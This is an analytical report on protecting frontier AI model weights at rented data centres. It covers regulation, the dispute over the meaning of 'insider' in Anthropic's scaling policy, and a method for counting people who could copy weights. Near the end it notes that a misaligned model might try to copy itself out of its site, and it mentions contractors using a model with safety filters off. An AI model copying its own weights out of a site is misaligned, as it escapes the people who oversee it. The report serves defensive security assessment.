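The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models responsible for the cybersecurity of those models and their physical infrastructure, wherever they rent it. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its suggested measures include letting only necessary staff into data centers and regularly inspecting the sites for unauthorised people and devices. A laboratory that rents can promise the Commission these measures but needs its landlord to carry them out. Data center and cloud companies in Europe have their own cybersecurity duties under the NIS2 directive, and national authorities can inspect them, but the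 directive does little for a laboratory whose machines are outside Europe, for example in Texas.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson's draft responds to that call and was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the personnel to a separate initiative. It therefore excludes almost everything a facility operator does and much of what repair staff do. NIST has also organized an event on current and upcoming standards with the Department of War's high-performance computing program, so the military may influence later standards.

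The NIST draft has no legal force over private companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects it to matter anyway, because NIST documents tend to end up in federal contracts, as SP 800-53 did. The firm also notes that the draft treats security as shared among operators, users and model owners but puts more weight on operators. At a site with a landlord and a neocloud, "operator" could mean either company. If the final text goes into contracts unchanged, each might reasonably argue that a particular duty belongs to the other.

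#### The Illinois audit law

The act that the Illinois governor signed on 6 July is the first in any US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York regulate the same companies without that requirement.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue, with their affiliates, above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework, and the auditor checks whether they comply with the act's requirements for it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by internal or external parties. The act does not define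 "unreleased", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that customers can use but cannot download, which matters a good deal for the rented sites that serve Claude.

Landlords, facility operators and neoclouds have no duties under these provisions unless they train such models themselves. SpaceXAI may well have these duties because it trains Grok, but its framework only has to cover its own models, so the auditor would have no reason to ask how it protects Anthropic's weights at Colossus.

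The act's reporting rule is also narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The theft of a model from a rented hall might not become reportable for years. The 72 hours start when the developer learns the facts, and a neocloud that noticed the theft would have no duty under the rule to tell the developer or the state.

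### Getting the auditor through the door

The Illinois act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, without taking notes or copies. These provisions describe access to documents, so an auditor could ask Anthropic for its contract with Fluidstack, Fluidstack's audit reports and any logs Anthropic holds. The act does not mention visits to another company's property. An auditor might argue that a visit is reasonably necessary, and the developer might agree, but the provider could still refuse.

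Entry therefore usually depends on more than one contract. The laboratory needs a clause in its contract with the neocloud that lets its auditor examine the servers, the management network and the repair records. That clause does not cover the landlord's guardroom, camera system or plant rooms, because the neocloud cannot grant rights that its lease does not give it. To examine those areas, the auditor needs the landlord's permission and probably an escort.

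Providers have fair reasons to resist on-site audits. Each visitor adds a security risk, and an auditor who works for several laboratories could learn something about one that would be useful to another. A provider might accept a short list of auditors it has vetted, visits limited to one customer's hall, and a rule that auditors may inspect records but not copy them. Requiring several weeks' notice should be harder to justify, because staff could correct the access list before anyone compares it with the badge system.

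A laboratory gets the best inspection terms by negotiating them before it signs a lease. At Hawesville, where Anthropic rents directly from TeraWulf, one inspection clause could cover both the guards and the building. The first halls there are due to open shortly before the Illinois audits begin. If the lease has no such clause yet, Anthropic would have to request an amendment, and TeraWulf could ask for something in return.

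## Whether a provider's staff count as insiders

An AI laboratory decides in its own safety framework which thieves it will try to stop. If it rents its machines, one undefined term can determine whether the framework covers theft by the cloud company's administrators and technicians. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued publicly with two Anthropic employees about one such term, "insider".

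Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that calls for stronger safeguards on more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards in dispute, known as ASL-3. They are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Some limit what users can get out of the model, and others protect its weights from non-state attackers.

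### The definitions of May 2025

Under version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" to meet its ASL-3 security standard. The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack.

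In a footnote to the words "internal employees", Anthropic distinguished basic from sophisticated insider risk. It promised robust controls against basic insider risk, which comes from an insider without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to such systems. Anthropic put that risk out of scope, along with state-compromised insiders.

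"Sophisticated" is a confusing label because it describes a person's access, not their skill. Under these definitions, an expert hacker in Anthropic's marketing department without access to the relevant systems is a basic insider, while an engineer of ordinary ability who maintains them is a sophisticated one. The footnote also doesn't define who counts as an insider.

Until that month, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons threat it was considering involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able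 to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

### Habryka's case for a breach

Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) starts from the claim that a laboratory's weights are no more secure than its computing provider.

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
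2. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds in many regions, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would offer it too. Its weights must therefore be in many ordinary data centers.
3. Anthropic probably has no cameras in those buildings, and no access logs that it can be sure nobody has altered.
4. A senior executive at one of the three companies could therefore get a team to the machines, for example by editing the access logs or by diverting a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
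5. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy, and he objected that the policy promised something Anthropic was not doing. He did not call this especially reckless, and he wasn't sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

The five steps are not equally well supported. Anyone can check the second by looking at which regions offer Claude. The third is a guess about private contracts, but it is plausible because operators such as Digital Realty share logs only for investigations. For the fifth, Habryka relied partly on Anthropic's paper on confidential inference. He took its timing and framing as a sign that the data centers Anthropic used did not yet follow the paper's recommendations. That is weak evidence, because a company can also publish recommendations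 that it has already adopted in some places.

Habryka also considered whether the cloud companies might be among the ten or so excluded groups. He argued that a provider would not need a new kind of attack to steal weights from its own machines, and that a list that included Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations. In a postscript he guessed that Microsoft's data centers were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's, but said he was not confident. His only evidence was Microsoft's general reputation, so an assessor should give the guess little weight.

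### Anthropic's two answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deployed its models, including cloud environments. He wrote that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named and that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked Clinton whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with the backing of its senior executives. If so, Habryka would accept that Anthropic was meeting its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May change had dealt with the concern, and added some remarks off the record.

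Clinton's public statement does not answer Habryka's question. Anthropic could apply the same controls everywhere even if none of them restrained the company that runs the machines. For example, a rule that two Anthropic employees must approve any access to the weights restrains Anthropic's engineers in an Amazon data center, but not Amazon's. The ASL-3 report of May 2025 explains how some safeguards carry over to other companies' environments, but those safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous answers, protect against customers who misuse Claude, not against a provider that copies it.

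Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered differently, writing that the May change had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He had looked up "insider risk" and thought CISA's definition supported his reading. He also thought it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, because such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons and companies already have an interest in keeping the group small and vetted. His main worry about models at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, so he thought it enough to stop most opportunistic thieves.

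They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the readers he had asked had expected 50 to 100. He did not show how he reached either number. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders covered by the definition, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

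Habryka objected that Anthropic had written "access to systems that process model weights", which is much broader than authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky then said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people authorised to access the weights. He had asked around but still did not know why the footnote was worded that way.

This undermined his first answer. A cloud technician who can open the server but has no permission to see the weights is not a sophisticated insider on Karnofsky's understanding, so the May change does not exclude the technician. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but said he was not personally confident of that. Anthropic's defense then depended on how strong its controls were, which Clinton could not discuss. Habryka later lowered his estimate to hundreds, or perhaps only tens, of people outside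 Anthropic with both motive and opportunity.

### One word, three meanings

The table applies version 2.2 to four people under each meaning raised in the argument. "Covered" means Anthropic had promised protection against that person.

| Person | If insiders are Anthropic's own staff | If insiders are all who can reach the machines | If sophisticated insiders are only those authorised to access weights |
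|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with approved access to weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud administrator working with his employer's espionage team | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Cloud technician whom criminals have bribed | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| Cloud executive who orders a theft | Covered | Excluded, if he can request access | Covered, unless he has authorised access |

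The wording favours the first meaning. Anthropic attached the footnote to the phrase "internal employees" and justified the May change by the small number of *employees* who could steal a model. It dealt with cloud companies in a separate requirement to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists the ASL-3 measures it was planning in October 2024, which also mention insider risk as something to teach employees about.

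CISA defines insiders more broadly, as anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, which can include contractors and vendors. This does not resolve the case of a rented server, because an Amazon technician has authorised access to Amazon's machine but not to the Anthropic weights on it. RAND's report on securing weights is also unclear. Karnofsky searched it and found one passage that gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are others, but nearly everywhere else it mentions only employees.

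Habryka therefore had the better reading of the text, and the May change probably did not exclude a cloud company's staff. But his claim that Anthropic was "probably" in breach was stronger than the public evidence supports. The standard required protection against "most attackers", which leaves some room for failure, and whether a provider could have taken the weights depends on controls that neither side described.

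The second meaning, under which insiders are all those who can reach the machines, also has the odd result that a laboratory promises protection against fewer people when it gives a provider's staff more access. The argument in 2025 was about three companies with long experience of guarding customers' data. Since then Anthropic has begun to run Claude at Colossus, where its competitor SpaceXAI probably administers the servers. Under the second meaning, version 2.2 would not have promised protection against a Grok developer who had an administrator account there.

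### Would a provider steal weights?

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would agree to such theft, at least until AI was far more capable. Habryka also thought it unlikely, and put the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6%. Both were guessing about what executives would do in private. A year without a known theft would hardly test Habryka's estimate, since a successful thief would have strong reasons to hide the theft.

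On X, Habryka gave an example of how the motive could grow. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and that stealing Claude would make this 10 percentage points more likely. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the theft would pay unless exposure cost more than 30% of that value:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.10 × 0.30

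The example identifies the important quantities, but Habryka did not claim that the numbers were true at the time. It also treats the decision as one for shareholders, although the executives who gave the order would risk prison. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would lose customers well beyond AI if the public learned that they had raided a customer's machines. SpaceXAI has a smaller cloud business to lose, although Anthropic's payments make up a large part of its parent company's revenue.

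#### Detection

Habryka believed that Anthropic's position rested partly on the assumption that providers who stole model weights would very likely be caught. This has some merit, since a team would need help from people who manage access, logs or networks, and any of them could report the theft. Anthropic might also recognise its own model if the thief sold a service based on Claude. But a rival could learn a great deal by studying the weights in private, and in the scenario Habryka described, the company under suspicion also keeps the records.

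A recent case gives a little evidence about how well a company detects misuse by its suppliers' staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies working for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models remotely. They used it on Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outsider in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights, and using a model remotely is much easier than copying it.

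Public evidence is not enough to determine how likely Anthropic would be to notice a theft at a provider's site. Anthropic's contracts with the provider could settle the question, because they would show whether it receives door logs and repair records and whether it can compare them with anything the provider does not control.

#### The law

In the US, stealing trade secrets is a crime, and the victim can also sue. Habryka accepted that such a theft would be a scandal about as large as Volkswagen's, in which the carmaker fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. He used the comparison to show that executives at large companies sometimes commit serious crimes, and he thought Volkswagen had much less to gain than the company committing the theft would.

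The Volkswagen case also shows that deterrence depends on detection. The fraud came to light after independent researchers measured the emissions of cars on the road, which they could do because anyone can buy a car and test it. Nobody outside a cloud company can inspect its data halls in the same way, so the law probably deters a provider less than the size of the penalties suggests. It may deter a lone technician even less if someone has offered him enough money and a way out of the country.

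#### Capability

The evidence is strongest on whether a provider's staff could get a model's weights. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team able to do this. One commenter replied that cloud companies build their systems to resist their own staff, citing AWS's Nitro design and the NCC Group review. Habryka answered that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could get the weights from a typical rack running Claude.

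They were partly discussing different attackers. Nitro defends against a dishonest employee, but in Habryka's scenario the company itself decides to steal, and it can reassign the people who would object. The interposer attacks of 2025 support Habryka on physical access, though nobody has publicly demonstrated the theft of a frontier model this way. The public evidence makes theft by a determined provider look feasible, but not as easy as Habryka suggested. It doesn't show which controls Anthropic had in place.

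### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Habryka would have preferred an explicit exception for major computing providers. Failing that, he suggested that Anthropic use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic has not adopted any of the three corrections. The word "insider" remains undefined, and the policy does not mention the staff of computing providers. None of the changes that Anthropic lists between versions 3.0 and 3.4 address either point. In one place Anthropic refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so the word now covers more than employees. In another it counts its own AI systems as insiders.

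However, the dispute over scope has mostly lost its original basis, because Anthropic no longer lists the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it makes separate recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that stealing the weights will not make individuals and fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

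That recommendation depends on what a thief could do with the model, regardless of who employs the thief. It plainly covers a bribed technician who sells Claude's weights to terrorists, but probably not a cloud company that copies Claude to improve its own models, unless the copy then reaches someone more dangerous. This is close to Karnofsky's view in 2025 and is a reasonable way to set priorities for preventing weapons attacks, but it is much less useful to an assessor who also cares about commercial theft.

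For models that could automate much of AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. If such a regime existed and included Google and SpaceXAI, a laboratory could rent machines from both and follow the recommendation without defending itself against either company. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

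People outside Anthropic may still get an answer about its providers. The policy now requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports that describe its security measures and how well they work, and one of these reports has an appendix on the security of model weights. Anthropic can remove details from the public version to meet its contracts with other companies, and contracts with providers are an obvious reason to do so. External reviewers receive a fuller copy. The policy requires external review when a report covers models above the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for it. A reviewer could ask which controls would stop a provider's administrator and publish a judgment without naming the provider.

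Other documents avoid the ambiguity of "insider". The Illinois audit law refers to "internal or external parties", so a developer has to describe its protections against a cloud technician whether he counts as internal or external. The SL5 draft uses vetting levels instead. A laboratory that rents compute could also avoid the ambiguity by stating in its framework whether it promises protection against the cloud company's executives, administrators and repair staff, addressing each group separately. It could do so without revealing any of its controls.

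## How to assess a site role by role

Anyone who can copy the weights is a risk regardless of employer, so an assessor does not have to settle who counts as an insider. An assessor still needs a method, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that laboratories and data center operators have to improvise their own controls without a proven basis for assessing them. A workable procedure has seven steps.

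1. List every company at the site, including subcontractors and their subcontractors.
2. Answer the four questions (title, facility operation, network and firmware management, physical touch) for the land, the building, the chips and the networks.
3. List the routes by which someone could copy the weights.
4. For each route, count the people who could use it alone.
5. Ask for evidence of each answer: a contract clause, an access log and a live test.
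6. Record what is still unknown.
7. Repeat the work when a contract, a construction phase or an operator changes.

### Companies and roles

The SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues includes a NIST control for recording each supplier's contract, the goods or services it covers, the systems that depend on them, and how critical those systems are. NIST asks only for direct suppliers, but the draft's guidance extends the list to all suppliers. Without that extension, a laboratory at a rented site that deals only with a neocloud would list just one supplier.

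Lists of subcontractors go out of date, so it helps to compare them with the employers recorded in the badge system. This can reveal companies missing from the lists, such as a cleaning firm with six working badges.

An invented site illustrates the second step. A laboratory rents machines from a cluster operator, which rents a hall from a landlord. The landlord pays a separate facility operator to run the building, and a leasing company owns the chips.

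| Part of the site | Who holds title? | Who runs it? | Who manages its networks and firmware? | Who can touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Landlord | Facility operator | Facility operator (gates, cameras) | Facility operator, landlord |
| Building | Landlord | Facility operator | Facility operator (building controls) | Facility operator, landlord |
| Chips | Leasing company | Cluster operator | Cluster operator | Cluster operator's technicians, and anyone else with a key to the hall |
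| Networks | Cluster operator | Cluster operator | Cluster operator | The same people as for the chips |

The leasing company owns the most expensive equipment, but none of its employees has a badge or an account. The laboratory is missing from the table, although its staff can reach the weights by logging in to the servers. The table shows which companies to ask about, but an assessor still has to work out what their staff can do.

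### Routes to the weights

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones, which make a useful checklist for remote routes. The computing zone runs the models, the storage zone holds the data, the access zone connects users and outside networks, and administrators work in the management zone. The storage zone can exchange data and models with systems elsewhere, so some routes may start at a backup in another building. The NIST draft excludes buildings and staff, so the assessor has to add physical routes, such as opening a server, removing a drive or tampering with a part at a repair depot.

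RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights is a good check on the result. RAND (2024) included a method if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to attacks for which there was no public evidence. An assessor who leaves a method out should therefore have a reason specific to the site.

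A person can use a route alone if he could get a copy of the weights without anyone else approving, accompanying or helping him. The site's exposure is then the number of distinct people in all these groups together:

exposure = |G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ|

Each G is the group of people who can use a given route acting alone. The symbol ∪ means the groups are merged, so a person who can use three routes still counts once. Everyone who knows the password to a shared account counts. For an automated account, the assessor should count the people who can obtain its credentials or change the program that uses them.

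In 2024, RAND advised laboratories to reduce the number of people authorised to access weights. Exposure also includes people who could access the weights without permission.

### Counting the people at the invented site

Suppose the laboratory has not encrypted the storage drives, so anyone alone in the hall could leave with a copy of the weights. Visiting contractors are never alone there, because an employee of the facility operator always accompanies them.

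| Group | People | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 40 | Logging in to the servers |
| Cluster operator's BMC administrators | 25 | Controlling the servers remotely |
| Cluster operator's technicians | 30, of whom 10 are also BMC administrators | Opening the servers |
| Facility operator's staff | 20 | Entering the hall |
| Landlord's staff | 5 | Entering the hall with master keys |

The cluster operator has 45 people on the list (25 + 30 − 10). The list has 110 people in total (40 + 45 + 20 + 5), and 70 of them work for other companies.

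The laboratory now considers two changes. It could buy the building, which would remove only the landlord's five employees, assuming it kept the same facility operator. Or it could leave ownership unchanged, give BMC administration to 15 of its own staff, and hire 20 escorts to accompany everyone else who enters the hall. The cluster operator's technicians and the building staff would still do their jobs but could no longer act alone.

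| Arrangement | Laboratory staff | Outsiders | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Laboratory buys the building | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| Laboratory runs the BMCs and escorts everyone else | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Both changes | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The last row matches the one above it because the escorts already cover the landlord's staff. If the laboratory could take the administrators and escorts from its existing 40 people, the total would fall to 40, but those roles probably need different people with different skills.

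### Evidence, gaps and changes

A contract clause shows what a company has promised, a log shows what its systems recorded, and a live test shows what happens on the day of the test. It is best to get all three for each important claim.

| Claim | Contract clause | Record | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only listed people can enter the hall | Landlord admits nobody else except in an emergency | Door log, compared with the list | Try a badge that should no longer work |
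| Technicians never work alone | An escort attends every repair | Work orders, compared with the escorts' shifts | Visit unannounced during a night repair |
| Only named people can administer the BMCs | Operator must report each new account | Login records from every BMC | Try an account that should no longer work |
| Nobody can send weights out over the management network | Limit on outgoing data | Daily traffic totals | Send a dummy file as large as the model |

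The last test has a basis in NIST's catalog, where NIST tells organisations to test regularly whether data can get out. The assessor needs written permission from a senior manager at each company involved, but the people on shift should not know about the test in advance.

Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department shows why documents are not enough. ProPublica found that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the department's computer systems, supervised by security-cleared Americans called "digital escorts". In its security plan, Microsoft told the department that a screened operator escorted any unscreened staff who needed access. According to ProPublica, the plan did not mention that some of the unscreened staff were foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. An assessor checking the plan for an escort rule would have found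 one, but a list of the engineers' and escorts' names, employers and locations would have been more useful.

An assessment should record unknown answers as unknown. If the facility operator at the invented site refused to say how many of its people had badges, the exposure would be recorded as "at least 90". Outsiders often lack such answers, and at Abilene they cannot even name the facility operator. A refusal does not prove poor security, but the laboratory should not treat the missing number as zero.

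NIST advises organisations to assess a system before they select, accept, modify or update it. For a computing site, that means repeating the count of people with access before a new hall opens or a new operator takes over, while a laboratory can still refuse to move its model weights in. During a handover, the count includes both operators' staff until somebody cancels the old badges and accounts. A sale of the building may need only a quick check that the same people still have access.

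### What the count ignores

The measure weights everyone equally. One of the landlord's five employees may be unable to tell a server from a switch, while a BMC administrator could probably plan a theft in an afternoon. It also leaves out motive, so an engineer who works for a rival developer counts the same as an engineer at a company with no models of its own. An assessor could handle both problems by separately listing the most capable people and those with the strongest motives.

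Collusion is harder to deal with. If every route required two people, the exposure would be zero, but two willing people could still steal the weights, and twenty escorts can form 190 pairs. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that the SL5 draft is meant to stop as an operation of about 1,000 experts, working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker could approach many of the people on the list, and the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

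The figure of 75 also depends on the escorts. If they stopped accompanying people, the 30 technicians, 20 facility staff and five landlord's employees could act alone again. The exposure would then be 130, more than the original 110, because the laboratory would have added 35 people of its own. This could well happen, because filling one post around the clock takes about 4.7 people. Twenty escorts therefore provide only four at any hour, and a large hall may have more than four visitors.

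Finally, the count covers only people with access to the site, so it excludes outside hackers, as well as factory workers who could alter a part before delivery. It also excludes AI systems, which the SL5 draft treats as a distinct insider threat because a misaligned model might try to copy itself out. If a laboratory or cluster operator lets AI agents administer servers, the assessor should list those agents and their permissions.

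### What each remedy leaves open

#### Keys that the laboratory holds

A laboratory can deliver encrypted weights to a site and release the key only to machines that pass attestation. NVIDIA has published a similar design for companies that want to run someone else's model on their own premises. The model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights, the host controls the inputs, outputs and logs, and both can verify that the model is running in the approved environment.

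In its paper on confidential inference, Anthropic treats protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate matters. A provider that advertises confidential computing may be referring only to users' data, so the assessor should ask whether it also protects the model weights.

At the invented site, encryption would make a stolen drive useless. That might take many of the building staff off the list, but anyone who could spend time alone with an open server should stay on it, because the weights may still be readable in accelerator memory. Jain and colleagues propose splitting and rearranging the weights in that memory, so that a thief who read it would struggle to reassemble the model. *AI Security Priorities* recommends developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing on them internally and offer only a minimal interface.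 Such a module would remove much more of the risk, but nobody can buy one yet.

Laboratory staff who can approve the release of a key also count towards the exposure. The laboratory can remove them from the list by splitting each key so that no one person has all of it. The SL5 draft suggests this as one way to enforce approval by two people.

#### Management networks that the laboratory runs

If the laboratory runs the management network, the cluster operator's administrators lose their remote access. Technicians still have to handle the servers, and someone at the rack can often reset a BMC to its factory settings. The laboratory should monitor for resets and check each server's settings before it goes back into use.

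The cluster operator may also want an emergency account in case the laboratory's network fails at night. The request is reasonable, but everyone who can get the password then belongs on the list. The laboratory could keep the password, release it for one repair at a time and change it after each repair.

#### Guards and escorts

The Microsoft case also shows that an escort can be present but of little use. According to ProPublica, an engineer would describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would copy the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. The escorts often lacked the expertise to spot a problem. Some were former military personnel whose main qualification was a security clearance.

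The Defense Department has since limited work on its cloud systems to people from non-adversarial countries and required their escorts to have technical knowledge of what they supervise, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). A laboratory could adopt the escort rule for repairs. An assessor could test it by asking an escort to explain what the technician has just done.

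The laboratory's own guards are useful mainly at the door of the hall, where they can refuse someone the facility operator's guards would admit and keep the laboratory's own record of who came in. They do not stop a technician with a valid work order from doing something harmful inside a server.

#### Audit and removal rights

A laboratory can use audit rights to discover that a technician has been working alone at night, and removal rights to act on the discovery. A useful removal clause would require the operator to cancel a named person's badge and accounts within hours, without the laboratory having to prove wrongdoing. The clause should cover only access, because employment law may limit what the operator can do about the person's job.

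Both rights are usually exercised after something has gone wrong, when the weights may already have been stolen. They are also hard to use against a whole company, especially a cluster operator that holds the lease on the hall, such as Fluidstack at Lake Mariner.

#### Duties passed to subcontractors

The laboratory usually has no contract with the guard company, so if the company ignores the security terms in its subcontract, the laboratory has to rely on the provider to enforce them. The laboratory can ask for a clause in the subcontract that lets it enforce the terms directly, although each extra company in the chain makes this harder to get. NIST suggests checking whether suppliers are under foreign ownership or influence, and whether they can assess their own suppliers. An assessor could ask the neocloud when it last checked its cabling firm and what it found.

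The contract also has to specify the duties. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalog, against 31 of the more feasible ways of stealing weights. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. Before signing, the laboratory and its provider could name one responsible company beside each control. RAND designed the controls to be adopted step by step within six to 12 months, but a rented site may take longer if a landlord has to agree to some of them.

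### RAND's secure inference data center

Most of these remedies add protection to an ordinary data center. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes a building designed from the start to run finished models at SL5. The design divides the building's systems into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It includes only the features the facility needs and uses formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification, for the parts that need the highest assurance.

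A data diode is useful because no administrator can reverse it by changing a setting. But a model that answers questions has to both receive and send data, so one-way links alone are not enough. The design also includes protocols for exchanges between the separated parts, and RAND would formally verify those protocols.

RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 but now says companies can build SL5 facilities with proven technologies. The two statements are compatible because the new design gives up much of what a commercial service needs. It has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Detailed design and prototyping remain to be done, so the claim that it can be built today has not been tested in practice.

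Fixed software would seriously hamper a laboratory that often updates its models and the programs that serve them. It rules out most training, where the code and weights change constantly. Restricted access would presumably mean fewer repairs and more idle machines, but fewer people could reach the weights. Somebody would still have to own, guard, power and repair the building, though the laboratory would shift some of its trust from those people to the designers, builders and chip makers.

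### When a specialist operator is the safer choice

At the invented site, replacing 70 outsiders with 35 laboratory staff reduced the exposure from 110 to 75. This makes theft less likely only if each new person is, on average, less than twice as likely to steal the weights as each person they replaced (70 ÷ 35 = 2). A laboratory that hired 35 people in a hurry might not meet this condition, while an established operator may have watched its staff work for years and know which of them cut corners.

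The 15 new BMC administrators could also expose every server to outside hackers by mistake, for example by falling behind on firmware updates, as a small team easily can. Doing the work in-house does not guarantee protection against the strongest attackers either, because foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems, as IAPS notes.

Some specialists also limit what their own staff can do. If Amazon's Nitro design works as NCC Group's review suggests, a company with many thousands of employees could add fewer people to the list than a laboratory team of 15 administrators with full access, so the provider's size alone could mislead an assessor.

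Splitting the roles between companies can also protect the laboratory if no company has a complete route to the weights. Suppose the laboratory at the invented site encrypted its drives, and the only remaining attack required both opening a server and having an administrator account. Only the ten people who do both jobs could carry it out alone. If one company did the repairs and another the administration, nobody could do so alone, and executives at either company who wanted the weights would have to recruit someone at the other. The SL5 draft applies the same principle to equipment by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on each link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

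With unencrypted drives, the split adds to the exposure, because the landlord, the facility operator and the cluster operator each have people who could take a drive without help. NIST warns that using more varied technology makes a system more complex and can lead to mistakes. The same is true of using more companies, as the cabling technician's forgotten badge showed.

The case for a specialist is strongest when the laboratory is small, the main threat is outside hackers or criminals, and the operator can prove that its own staff cannot act alone. It is much weaker when the operator develops competing models, as SpaceXAI does, or refuses to share logs. It also weakens as the laboratory gains enough experienced staff to cover every shift.

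A laboratory can take over roles in stages. It could begin by managing the encryption keys, which takes few people, and leave power, cooling and repairs to the operator. It could take over BMC administration once its own team has kept a smaller cluster up to date for a year.
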